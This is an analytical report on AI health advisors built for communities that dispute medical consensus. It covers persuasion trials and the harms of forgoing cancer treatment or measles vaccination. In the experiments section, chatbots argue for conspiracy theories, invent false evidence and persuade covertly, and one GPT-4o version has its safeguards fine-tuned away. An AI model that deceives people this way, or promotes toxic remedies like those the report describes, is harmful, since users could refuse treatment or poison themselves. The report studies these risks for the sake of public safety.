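Most people who use an advisor on vaccines or natural cures probably already follow the person who promotes it. Adams announces Enoch to his own audience, and people who buy a phone that comes with Enoch have usually chosen to avoid mainstream technology. People seldom reach low-credibility health sites through a general search, so few others are likely to find the chatbot by chance.

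Such an advisor would then mainly deepen beliefs its users already lean towards, which could still be harmful. For each person who is certain that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, more than five think it is probably true, and an advisor with an answer to every doubt might turn some of this larger group into firm believers.

Influencers are the most plausible route to new users. According to a May 2026 Pew Research Center report, summarised in Harvard Health Publishing's *Many older adults get health information from self-defined experts online*, half of adults under 50 and up to 35% of older adults get health information from influencers and podcasters, most of whom are not health professionals. A popular podcaster could introduce an advisor to younger people who already use chatbots but don't read Natural News. Influencers can also post screenshots of an advisor's answers,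 as they have done with Uncensored AI, so their followers would see the claims without using the chatbot.

An advisor for people with ME/CFS or long Covid would probably attract users differently. Someone can develop a disputed illness without having distrusted medicine before, and may look for help straight after a disappointing appointment. Lyons and colleagues grouped sites by credibility rather than by illness, so their results may not apply to these patients.

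Hugging Face and the advisors' operators already hold better data. Hugging Face sells some publishers logs that include each downloader's country and scrambled identifiers that distinguish one downloader from another. An operator's server records could show how many visitors return, how long they talk and which site they came from. Outside researchers could add the web addresses of known advisors to a browsing study, but they would need a much bigger panel. A site with 270,000 American users reaches about 0.1% of adults, so a sample of 1,059 would include about one user. Such a study would also miss offline use on a phone.

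A pollster could ask people who use AI for health which chatbot they use and how they found it. To learn whether these advisors persuade new people to dispute medical consensus or strengthen the views of people who already do, researchers would also have to record what new users believed before their first conversation and question them again some months later.

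## Whether chatbots change health beliefs and choices

A chatbot can talk people into a false belief about as easily as out of one, at least if they were unsure beforehand. There is much less evidence that a conversation changes what people do about their health. In a large trial, talking to a chatbot made parents more inclined to vaccinate their children, but the effect was gone by 45 days and the trial found no increase in vaccinations.

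### Arguing for a false claim

The most direct test used conspiracy theories, only some of which concerned health. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

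The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove almost all its safeguards. Belief in the theory started at an average of 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be chance. Large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. The misleading chatbot raised belief modestly in many people, while the accurate one persuaded a smaller number to abandon the theory almost completely.

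People also liked the misleading chatbot more. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the accurate chatbot) and thought it gave them more new information. Trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who talked to the misleading chatbot, and by 0.37 among those who talked to the accurate one. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found half-credible, so a chatbot that argued for the theory was also telling them their instincts were right. The preference for the misleading chatbot is less certain than the finding about belief, because the accurate chatbot got better ratings when the team pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model argued as instructed.

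The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place, but the safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points.

In the third, the researchers told the same model, GPT-4o, to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by about 11. The increase was smaller partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. A model fine-tuned on a community's texts would probably switch sides less often. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it still raised belief by roughly 8 points, 64% of its earlier effect, by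 choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. An advisor trained on a one-sided selection of genuine studies could do the same.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which the researchers allowed to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
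| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 refused outright in 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%, so people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. Of the other three models, Claude had the largest effect and the smallest share of false claims, another sign that persuasion doesn't depend on false claims.

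GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a company can build a model that largely resists such instructions, but this resistance protects only people who use that model. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can train the resistance out of it. The version of GPT-4o used in the first experiment had lost its safeguards in much the same way.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and reported how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the chatbot argued for the theory, that share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and by less with Gemini. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe, though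 that caution may be weaker in a forum where everybody shares the belief.

### How well corrections work

At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told people in the misled group that the chatbot had deceived them. Its false claims were then rebutted one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, one participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction.

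These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. The people responsible for the deception admitted it and corrected it within minutes, before anyone had acted on the new belief or defended it to friends. Someone whose community advisor tells them chemotherapy is useless may believe it for months. The correction will then come from an oncologist, whom the advisor may have described as paid by drug companies. Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after the correction, so their result doesn't show how well a later correction works.

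### People who have already made up their minds

The researchers deliberately studied only people who were unsure at the start, because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways to compare fairly. Many of the parents in KFF's poll who had skipped or delayed a vaccine were also unsure about several false claims. These parents resemble the participants much more than established members of an anti-vaccine group do.

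People who are already convinced are harder to persuade, but chatbots can still weaken their beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied Americans who already held conspiratorial views about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk. A chatbot that argued against those views lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat about something unrelated. This is a little over half the fall among the unsure participants, but the comparison is rough because the topics and methods differed.

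Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less inclined to think the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. After the Kirk conversations, the follow-up found no effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting, but a small fall in general conspiratorial thinking.

Neither set of experiments tests a chatbot that agrees with people who are already convinced, which is the more important case for a community advisor. Comparing belief ratings before and after use would be a poor way to study this. A member who is 95% sure that vaccines cause autism can rise by only 5 points, so the comparison would show almost no effect even if the advisor had a large influence. Its main influence might be to maintain the belief by supplying replies to objections from doctors or relatives. To detect that, researchers would have to present members with good counterarguments and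 see whether those with access to the advisor changed their minds less.

### Trials about vaccination

In the main vaccine trials, the researchers told the chatbot to support vaccination. Randomly assigning parents to a chatbot that argues against vaccination would be hard to justify, so the evidence about health has to come from chatbots that argue in favor of it.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. None of the parents knew their child to have had the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer and some throat cancers. On average, they rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

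One group of parents got no message. Another read about 600 words of material from their own country's health authorities. The other two talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote at its usual length for one of these groups and in short, conversational messages for the other.

| Compared with no message | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
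|---|---|---|---|
| Public health material | 0.53 | Still higher | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 | Still higher | No clear effect |

The figures are effect sizes, which are the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual answers. In this trial, an effect of 0.5 was very roughly 12 points on the 100-point scale.

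In none of the groups that received a message did parents report vaccinating more children than in the group that received none. The researchers suggest that 45 days may be too short to arrange an appointment, and they recruited slightly fewer parents than planned, so the trial could have missed a small effect. Dropout was also a problem. Seventy-two parents in the two chatbot groups began the session but did not finish it, compared with nine in the group that read the material. Parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines than those who stayed.

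A chatbot that could address each parent's own objection did no better than a page of plain text. If the same holds for arguments against vaccines, a well-written anti-vaccine website might persuade a hesitant parent as effectively as a chatbot trained on it.

Another trial suggests that conversation does have an advantage with people who are already sceptical. *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* describes an experiment with 743 vaccine sceptics, who either read a myth-busting fact sheet or had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation reduced their confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a Covid-19 vaccine by 4.3%. The fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9%. Neither method had a significant effect on scepticism about vaccines in general. The effect on intentions had diminished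 after a month. ChatGPT worked best with people who doubted that the vaccines were effective, and had only a limited effect on those who mistrusted institutions.

Some chatbots have changed behaviour as well as intentions. Sehgal and colleagues describe a trial in Chinese schools in which parents could use a chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks. These parents were substantially more likely than parents without it to book or obtain an HPV vaccination. Two other trials, of chatbots that ran partly or wholly on fixed rules, raised uptake of a pneumonia vaccine and of HIV self-testing. Those chatbots were part of an organised health service, so persuaded users could act straight away.

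Chatbots seem to have less influence on actions that take more effort. In a trial on bowel cancer, a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but did not affect their intention to have a colonoscopy, which is far more unpleasant and takes more arranging.

This difference could favour an advisor that argues against treatment. A parent persuaded to vaccinate must still book an appointment and take the child to it, but one persuaded not to vaccinate doesn't have to do anything. The lack of extra vaccinations in the HPV trial is therefore weak evidence that a sceptical chatbot would leave vaccination rates unchanged. Replacing chemotherapy with a clinic's herbal programme takes more effort than skipping a vaccination, and a patient part-way through treatment has scheduled appointments and a medical team encouraging them to continue.

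### Open persuasion

Chatbots can be more persuasive than skilled human advocates when people agree to a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading commercial models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about British political issues. Relative to a chat on a neutral subject, the models shifted people's agreement by about 13 percentage points. Champion debaters, who had been paid to prepare, shifted it by 8.3 points, and ordinary people by 4.7.

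The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

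Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' suspicions that a persuader was making things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). A community advisor that made many confident but false claims about a vaccine could therefore be persuasive, and its users would have little sense that anything was wrong.

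Even a model running on a phone is fast enough to have some of this advantage. At the reported speed of Enoch, about four words a second, a 294-word reply would take about 74 seconds, less time than a champion debater needed for 54 words. The study used only leading commercial models, so it is unclear whether a model small enough for a phone can fill the reply with equally convincing claims.

The researchers also tested a real decision by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The chatbot raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. But giving away part of a bonus on the same screen is very easy, so the decision is much closer to agreeing to a simple medical test than to turning down cancer treatment.

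Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on willingness to donate again was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The effect of a single conversation with a health advisor will probably fade similarly unless the user comes back or hears the same claims elsewhere in the community.

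### Hidden persuasion

A chatbot that argues covertly has far less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the normal version, and eight weeks later some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

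The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimated that these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions also had little effect when they did occur, an estimated 0.068 among people who had received the argument. The passages about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. A stray remark about vaccines in an advisor's answer on another subject would probably persuade few parents by itself.

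The result is reassuring about the risk of a company secretly slanting a general-purpose chatbot, but it applies less to a community advisor. People use a health advisor to ask about health, so the subject comes up all the time, and an advisor that promotes natural medicine has no reason to hide that it does. A worried parent who asks whether to vaccinate and argues with the answer is having a conversation similar to the open one.

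The voters, however, had their open conversation because researchers assigned it in a paid study, and the chatbot always argued against their existing view. People choose to use a community advisor, and many will already agree with it.

Some participants noticed the covert arguments. On average they rated the service as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it. Members of a community may not mind a bias they share, and some choose the advisor because of it.

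### Trust in wrong advice

People often cannot tell good medical advice from bad when both are fluent. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on a telemedicine site. Four doctors rated 44% of GPT-3's answers as low in accuracy, a category that included doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones. The study was published in *NEJM AI* the following year as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

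In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

| Source of the answer | Rated as valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly better than the doctors', but the difference could have been due to chance. In a separate experiment, participants who tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer were right about half the time.

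The doctors' answers were at some disadvantage because participants found them harder to understand, and several of the published examples are hurried and full of typing errors. Participants were also only imagining that they were the patient. Someone with a real lump or a sick child might read more carefully or be frightened enough to accept the first clear answer.

People who trust a chatbot's answer may still not act on it correctly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested 1,298 people in Britain on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say what was wrong and what to do, such as calling a family doctor or going to urgent care. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest could use their usual sources. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which summarizes the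 results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, people with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44%, no better than people without one.

Models like these get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, so lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out important details or got them wrong, and that the chatbots sometimes gave misleading information. A community advisor's users will have the same trouble describing their symptoms, so some will get poor advice whatever the model was trained on.

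### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that users lose faith in a consistently wrong advisor only if they find out about its errors. Participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered again. In the first four conversations, the advisor always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

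In the third experiment, the last question was one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Participants saw the correct answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% persuaded | 38% persuaded |
| Always wrong | 21% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, both chatbots persuaded about 90% of participants. Those participants had little confidence in their own last answer and were shown no correct answers. Trust generally began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

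In another experiment, Jones and colleagues had some participants play the advisor. The other participants talked to either a chatbot or a human advisor and weren't told which. They accepted the answer the advisor argued for in 83% of conversations with a chatbot and 65% of conversations with a human.

These were puzzles with no personal stakes, and most participants in the series were psychology students. But the finding about feedback still seems likely to matter in medicine, where feedback is slow and often misleading. Most colds clear up whatever the patient takes, so an advisor that recommends a useless herb will appear to be right. A parent who skips the measles vaccine will usually see no harm that year, because most unvaccinated children aren't exposed to the virus in any given year. An advisor could therefore give bad advice for a long time and still seem reliable to its users.

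People with a long illness may be better able to judge some of the advice they get. A person with ME/CFS who follows advice about pacing may find out within days whether it made them worse, although even this is hard to tell because symptoms also rise and fall on their own.

### Repeated use, expert labels and community endorsement

Users of a community advisor can return to it for months, it may present itself as an expert, and people they trust recommend it. Most persuasion experiments lack these features. Each could make the advisor more persuasive, but researchers have tested some far more than others.

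| Feature | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated use | Velez and colleagues: eight weeks of covert political argument | No clear sign that the effect grew |
| Repeated use | Jones and colleagues: five conversations with a chatbot that was always wrong | People went on accepting its answers if they got no feedback |
| Repeated use | School trial in China: two weeks of access to a chatbot supporting HPV vaccination | More vaccinations booked or obtained |
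| Label of expertise | Shekar and colleagues: answers labelled as coming from a doctor | More trust in accurate AI answers, but not in inaccurate ones |
| Community endorsement | None of the experiments here | Unknown |

Findings on repeated use depend on the kind of use studied. In the covert experiment, people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Even they averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, far fewer than somebody who asks an advisor about vaccines every week would have. Regular conversations might also renew a belief before it fades, in which case the steep decline after a single conversation would be a poor guide to the effect of regular use. The trial in China is the most encouraging evidence that continuing access can change behaviour, but it compared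 the chatbot with nothing, so a good leaflet might have worked as well.

Familiarity with a chatbot may add little to its influence. In the covert experiment, the effect was 0.060 among people who had trusted the service beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Using chatbots may teach people some caution, or people who are already cautious may use them more often.

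The test of expert labels found no effect on inaccurate answers, but it may have been too small to detect one. Its 100 participants each saw one of three labels, "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI", so only about 33 people saw each label. Community advisors also use a different kind of label, such as BrightU.AI's "wellness coach". People who distrust doctors might find that more persuasive than a medical title, which could even make them trust an answer less.

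Community endorsement is perhaps the most important of the three. Jones and colleagues point to decades of research showing that people rely more on messages from sources they consider credible. ChatGPT had little effect on the vaccine sceptics who mistrusted institutions, possibly because it repeated what those institutions say. An advisor recommended by the leader of a movement they admire would not have that problem. But the leader's followers probably share most of the leader's beliefs already, so endorsement might increase use of the advisor more than it changes what users believe.

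No published trial appears to have tested a community's own advisor on that community's members. Researchers could run one without exposing anyone to new anti-vaccine material by recruiting people who already use an advisor. For a randomly chosen half, they could add a second answer from the unmodified base model to each reply. Some months later, they could compare the two groups' beliefs and their vaccination or treatment records. If the second answer made no difference, that would suggest either that the advisor was not driving its users' choices or that its users had learned to ignore the second answer. Interviews could help to tell which.

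A trial would be easier to justify for an illness that lacks good medical evidence. Researchers could randomly offer people with ME/CFS an advisor trained on other patients' accounts, an ordinary chatbot or a well-written leaflet, since nobody knows which would help them most. They could measure symptoms and use of medical care as well as beliefs. Comparing the chatbots with the leaflet would show whether the conversation itself made a difference.

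## What following false health advice does to people

Someone who acts on false health advice may refuse a treatment that works, start it too late, take something poisonous, or pass an infection to others. The largest measured risk comes from refusing treatment for a curable cancer. Doctors have described an injury that followed advice from an ordinary chatbot, but no published case appears to involve a model fine-tuned for a community that disputes medical consensus.

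### Refusing cancer treatment

In 2018 Skyler Johnson and colleagues at Yale published a comparison of cancer patients who chose alternative medicine with similar patients who had conventional treatment. The National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death* reports that they searched the records of 1.68 million Americans with breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant organs. Only 281 had refused conventional treatment in favour of an alternative. The main analysis compared 280 of them with 560 patients who had accepted conventional treatment, according to Yale Cancer Center.

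Patients who relied on alternative medicine died at 2.5 times the rate of those who received conventional treatment (a hazard ratio of 2.5). Their death rate was about five times as high for breast and colorectal cancer, and more than twice as high for lung cancer. Death rates did not differ for prostate cancer, probably because it often grows so slowly that doctors only monitor it. Johnson told Cancer Health that 78% of the conventionally treated patients were alive after five years, compared with around 55% of the alternative-medicine group.

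*Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,157,219 women in the same national database who were diagnosed with breast cancer between 2011 and 2021.

| Treatment | Women | Alive after five years | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional only | 2,106,665 | 85.4% | 1 (by definition) |
| Conventional and alternative | 568 | 81.2% | 1.45 |
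| Alternative only | 273 | 60.1% | 3.67 |
| None | 49,713 | 47.8% | 3.53 |

The hazard ratios, unlike the survival percentages, are adjusted for age, cancer stage, other illnesses, income and insurance. After those adjustments, women who used only alternative medicine died at about the same rate as women who had no treatment.

The patients chose their own treatment, so the groups may have differed in ways that affect survival. In Johnson's study, the people who chose alternatives tended to be younger, healthier and richer, which should have helped them. But in the breast cancer study, the women who chose alternatives were twice as likely to have a recorded stage of III or IV (20.9% against 10.2%). In a critique of that study, *When “CAM” is not CAM*, Jeitler and Cramer (2026) point out that the stage was missing for more than a third of the women and that the adjustments left out tumour grade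 and receptor status, which affect both survival and the choice of treatment. They also object to the label "complementary and alternative medicine". The database records only treatment by people without medical training, whereas 43.6% of breast cancer patients in a national survey had used some complementary approach, mostly for purposes other than treating the cancer.

Hidden differences could explain part of the gap in survival, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it. Randomised trials have also shown that the main treatments these women refused save lives. The prostate result is further evidence against the idea that people who choose alternative medicine die sooner for unrelated reasons, although it comes from a small number of men.

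Patients who combine conventional and alternative medicine often skip part of the conventional treatment. Among women with stage I breast cancer, 35.1% of those who used both had radiotherapy, compared with 61.6% of those who used only conventional treatment. The NESS (2018), a sceptics' blog, gives similar figures from a second paper by Johnson's team, which compared 258 patients who used both with 1,032 who did not. About a third of those who used both refused chemotherapy, compared with 3.2% of the others, and their hazard ratio for death was 2.08 before the team adjusted for these refusals. An advisor could therefore do serious harm by talking a patient out of radiotherapy, even if she kept seeing her oncologist. Neither paper is evidence that massage or acupuncture alongside full treatment shortens anyone's life.

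Refusing treatment is also dangerous when it doesn't involve alternative medicine. *Understanding Surgery Refusal in Patients with Colorectal Liver Metastases*, a cohort study from June 2026, found that patients who accepted surgery lived for a median of 4.76 years, 2.3 years longer than those who refused it. After adjustment, patients who refused had almost twice the risk of death, though unrecorded frailty may explain some of the difference.

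### Starting treatment late

There is less evidence on delay. In the second Johnson paper, patients who used both kinds of medicine did not wait longer to begin conventional treatment. But the database recorded only initial treatment, so a patient who tried a diet for a year and then had surgery could count as someone who had refused surgery. Some of the deaths in the first study may therefore have resulted from delay. Jeffrey White of the National Cancer Institute warns that a cancer can advance during a delay until no treatment is likely to cure it.

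The harm from following false health advice may not be apparent to a patient for years. *From standard therapy refusal to rare metastases* describes a woman who had surgery for breast cancer but chose Chinese herbal medicine over the rest of the standard treatment. She had no detectable disease for four years, but then the cancer returned and eventually spread to her brain and thyroid. The case report does not establish whether the herbs had any effect. If a community's AI advisor had recommended them, its advice would have seemed right during those four years.

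Postponing a measles vaccination leaves a child unprotected at the age when the disease is most likely to put them in hospital. In the US in 2024, 52% of measles patients under five were hospitalized, compared with 25% of those aged 5 to 19 (CDC, 2026). Hospitals admitted some patients only to isolate them, so the gap in severe illness may be smaller.

### Toxic remedies

The World Health Organization and the CDC recommend vitamin A for serious cases of measles, under a doctor's supervision. It helps most when a child lacks the vitamin, and McGill University notes that studies in Japan, England and Italy found no benefit. The body stores excess vitamin A, so repeated large doses can damage the liver.

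During the 2025 measles outbreak in west Texas, a children's hospital in Lubbock found high vitamin A levels and abnormal liver function in fewer than 10 children admitted with measles (Texas Standard, *West Texas children treated for vitamin A toxicity as medical disinformation spreads*, 2025). Mukherjee, in *Some measles patients in West Texas show signs of vitamin A toxicity*, adds that none of these children had been vaccinated against measles. The hospital's chief medical officer had seen people take vitamin A to prevent measles as well as to treat it.

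America's Poison Centers (2025) received 86 reports of children's exposure to vitamin A in the first three months of 2025, about 24 (38.7%) more than a year earlier. Not every exposure causes symptoms. WRNJ Radio reported that the poisonings had not become more severe.

Chlorine dioxide, a bleach that some promoters sell as a cure for autism, cancer and infections, is more dangerous and has no medical use as a drink. The chemistry review *Chlorine Dioxide* explains that it changes the iron in haemoglobin so that the protein can no longer carry oxygen in the blood. In one case from 2015, a child who swallowed it by accident had dangerously low oxygen and needed a breathing tube. *A Case of Sodium Chlorite Toxicity Managed with Concurrent Renal Replacement Therapy* describes a man of 65 who accidentally drank a mouthful of sodium chlorite, which people use to make chlorine dioxide. He lost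 many of his red blood cells and his kidneys failed, so he needed dialysis. Neither patient was following health advice, so these cases show how the chemicals injure people but not how often people take them as remedies.

*Causes of Death during the Intravenous Infusion of Dimethylsulphoxide and Hydrogen Peroxide* describes a death with a much clearer link to advice. An alternative therapist had advised a 37-year-old woman to have infusions of hydrogen peroxide and dimethylsulphoxide, an industrial solvent, to "cure" a common genetic variant. During one infusion at a "natural medicine clinic", she struggled to breathe, vomited and lost consciousness, and she died. She needed a clinic to supply and administer those drugs, but a parent who asks a chatbot for a dose of vitamin A can buy it in a shop.

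### Infecting other people

The United States had 6,943 confirmed measles cases in 2026 by 3 December, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025 and 285 in 2024. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) relays the CDC's figures, which make 2026 the worst year for measles since 1991. About 11% of the patients, or 775 people, went into hospital. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. The CDC had counted only 2,465 cases by 6 August, before the outbreaks grew quickly in the autumn.

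*Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that the CDC lists 12 measles deaths in the United States in 2026, up from three in 2025, while state health departments count at least 15. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the country's measles elimination status on 17 November, after at least 12 months of continuous spread. In 2025, Mexico and Canada had larger outbreaks than the United States, with 6,428 and 5,436 cases respectively (PAHO, 2026). Of the 29 people who died across the Americas that year, 22 were Indigenous.

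Vaccination has fallen slowly in the United States, but measles is so contagious that even small declines matter. The share of kindergartners with both doses of the MMR vaccine fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, so the share missing at least one dose rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%. A community generally needs coverage above 95% to stop measles from spreading, and only 11 states still have it, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026).

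Much of the fall in vaccination seems to reflect parents' choices. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that 4.2% of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine, up from 3.6% a year earlier. Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so religious and personal exemptions account for the whole rise.

The people who suffer may not have made any decision about vaccination. *Characteristics of Patients Hospitalized with Measles During an Outbreak* (Wang, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 54 patients hospitalized in the first months of the Texas outbreak, which eventually reached 762 cases and killed two children. Of the 54 patients, 48 had no underlying illness and 38 needed extra oxygen. Four were in late pregnancy, and two of them gave birth in hospital to babies who already had measles. One of those babies later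 returned with symptoms of brain inflammation.

### Injuries after a chatbot's advice

In the best-known case, from 2025, a 60-year-old man arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* gives his bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with at most 7.3 in healthy people. He spent three weeks in hospital.

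The Jerusalem Post notes that his doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT had recommended eating bromide or had mentioned it as a substitute for some other purpose. They thought he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, which OpenAI has since replaced.

The lack of a similar report about a community advisor is only slightly reassuring. Few people may use these advisors, and patients who have learned from a chatbot to distrust doctors may not tell a doctor they used it. Case reports also favour unusual injuries. Bromide poisoning is so rare today that the doctors looked for an explanation, but a woman who died of breast cancer after refusing surgery on an advisor's advice would resemble many other patients who refused treatment.

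### A rough estimate of deaths

The number of cancer deaths that an advisor might cause is the product of four terms:

extra deaths = users with a new curable cancer × share persuaded × share who act × added risk of death

"Persuaded" here refers only to people who would have accepted treatment without the advisor. The estimate covers people diagnosed in one year and their deaths over the next five years.

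| Term | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a new curable cancer | 50 | 350 | 3,500 | Assumed: 0.5% of 10,000, 70,000 or 700,000 users |
| Share persuaded to refuse treatment | 1% | 5% | 20% | Assumed |
| Share of those who act on it | 5% | 20% | 50% | Assumed |
| Added risk of death | 10 points | 23 points | 30 points | Middle from Johnson's survival figures; others assumed |
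| **Extra deaths** | **0.0025** | **0.8** | **105** | Product |

The high result is 42,000 times the low one. Uncertainty about the number of users accounts for a factor of 70, the two behavioural shares together for 200, and the added risk for only 3, so better studies of cancer survival would hardly narrow the estimate. Operators could supply the number of users, but nobody has measured how many cancer patients forgo treatment because of an advisor.

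The middle column implies that 1% of users with a curable cancer would refuse treatment because of the advisor. That may be too high, since the database used by Ayoade and colleagues recorded only about 0.01% of women as relying entirely on alternative medicine. But the researchers suspect that many others were counted in the "no treatment" group, and an advisor's users probably already lean towards alternatives.

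The added risk of measles is much harder to estimate. Suppose 2,000 users have a child due for the vaccine, the advisor persuades 5% of them to refuse it, and half of those parents follow through. These assumed numbers would leave 50 more children unvaccinated. If the country has 5 million unvaccinated children (also assumed), this year's cases imply a risk of roughly 0.13% for each, or 0.07 extra cases among the 50. But if all 50 went to one school and the virus arrived there, most of them could catch it and pass it on. A community advisor is more likely than a general chatbot to produce such a cluster because its users may know one another.

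### What users may gain

An advisor could also help people, particularly when its suggestions don't replace treatment. Jeitler and Cramer write that many cancer patients want to relieve their symptoms and regain some control over their lives. Studies cited by Ayoade and colleagues found that acupuncture, massage and mindfulness eased symptoms and improved quality of life. If an advisor told a patient that acupuncture might ease her nausea, and trying it made chemotherapy easier to finish, she would be better off. Survival studies of people who refuse treatment would not detect this benefit.

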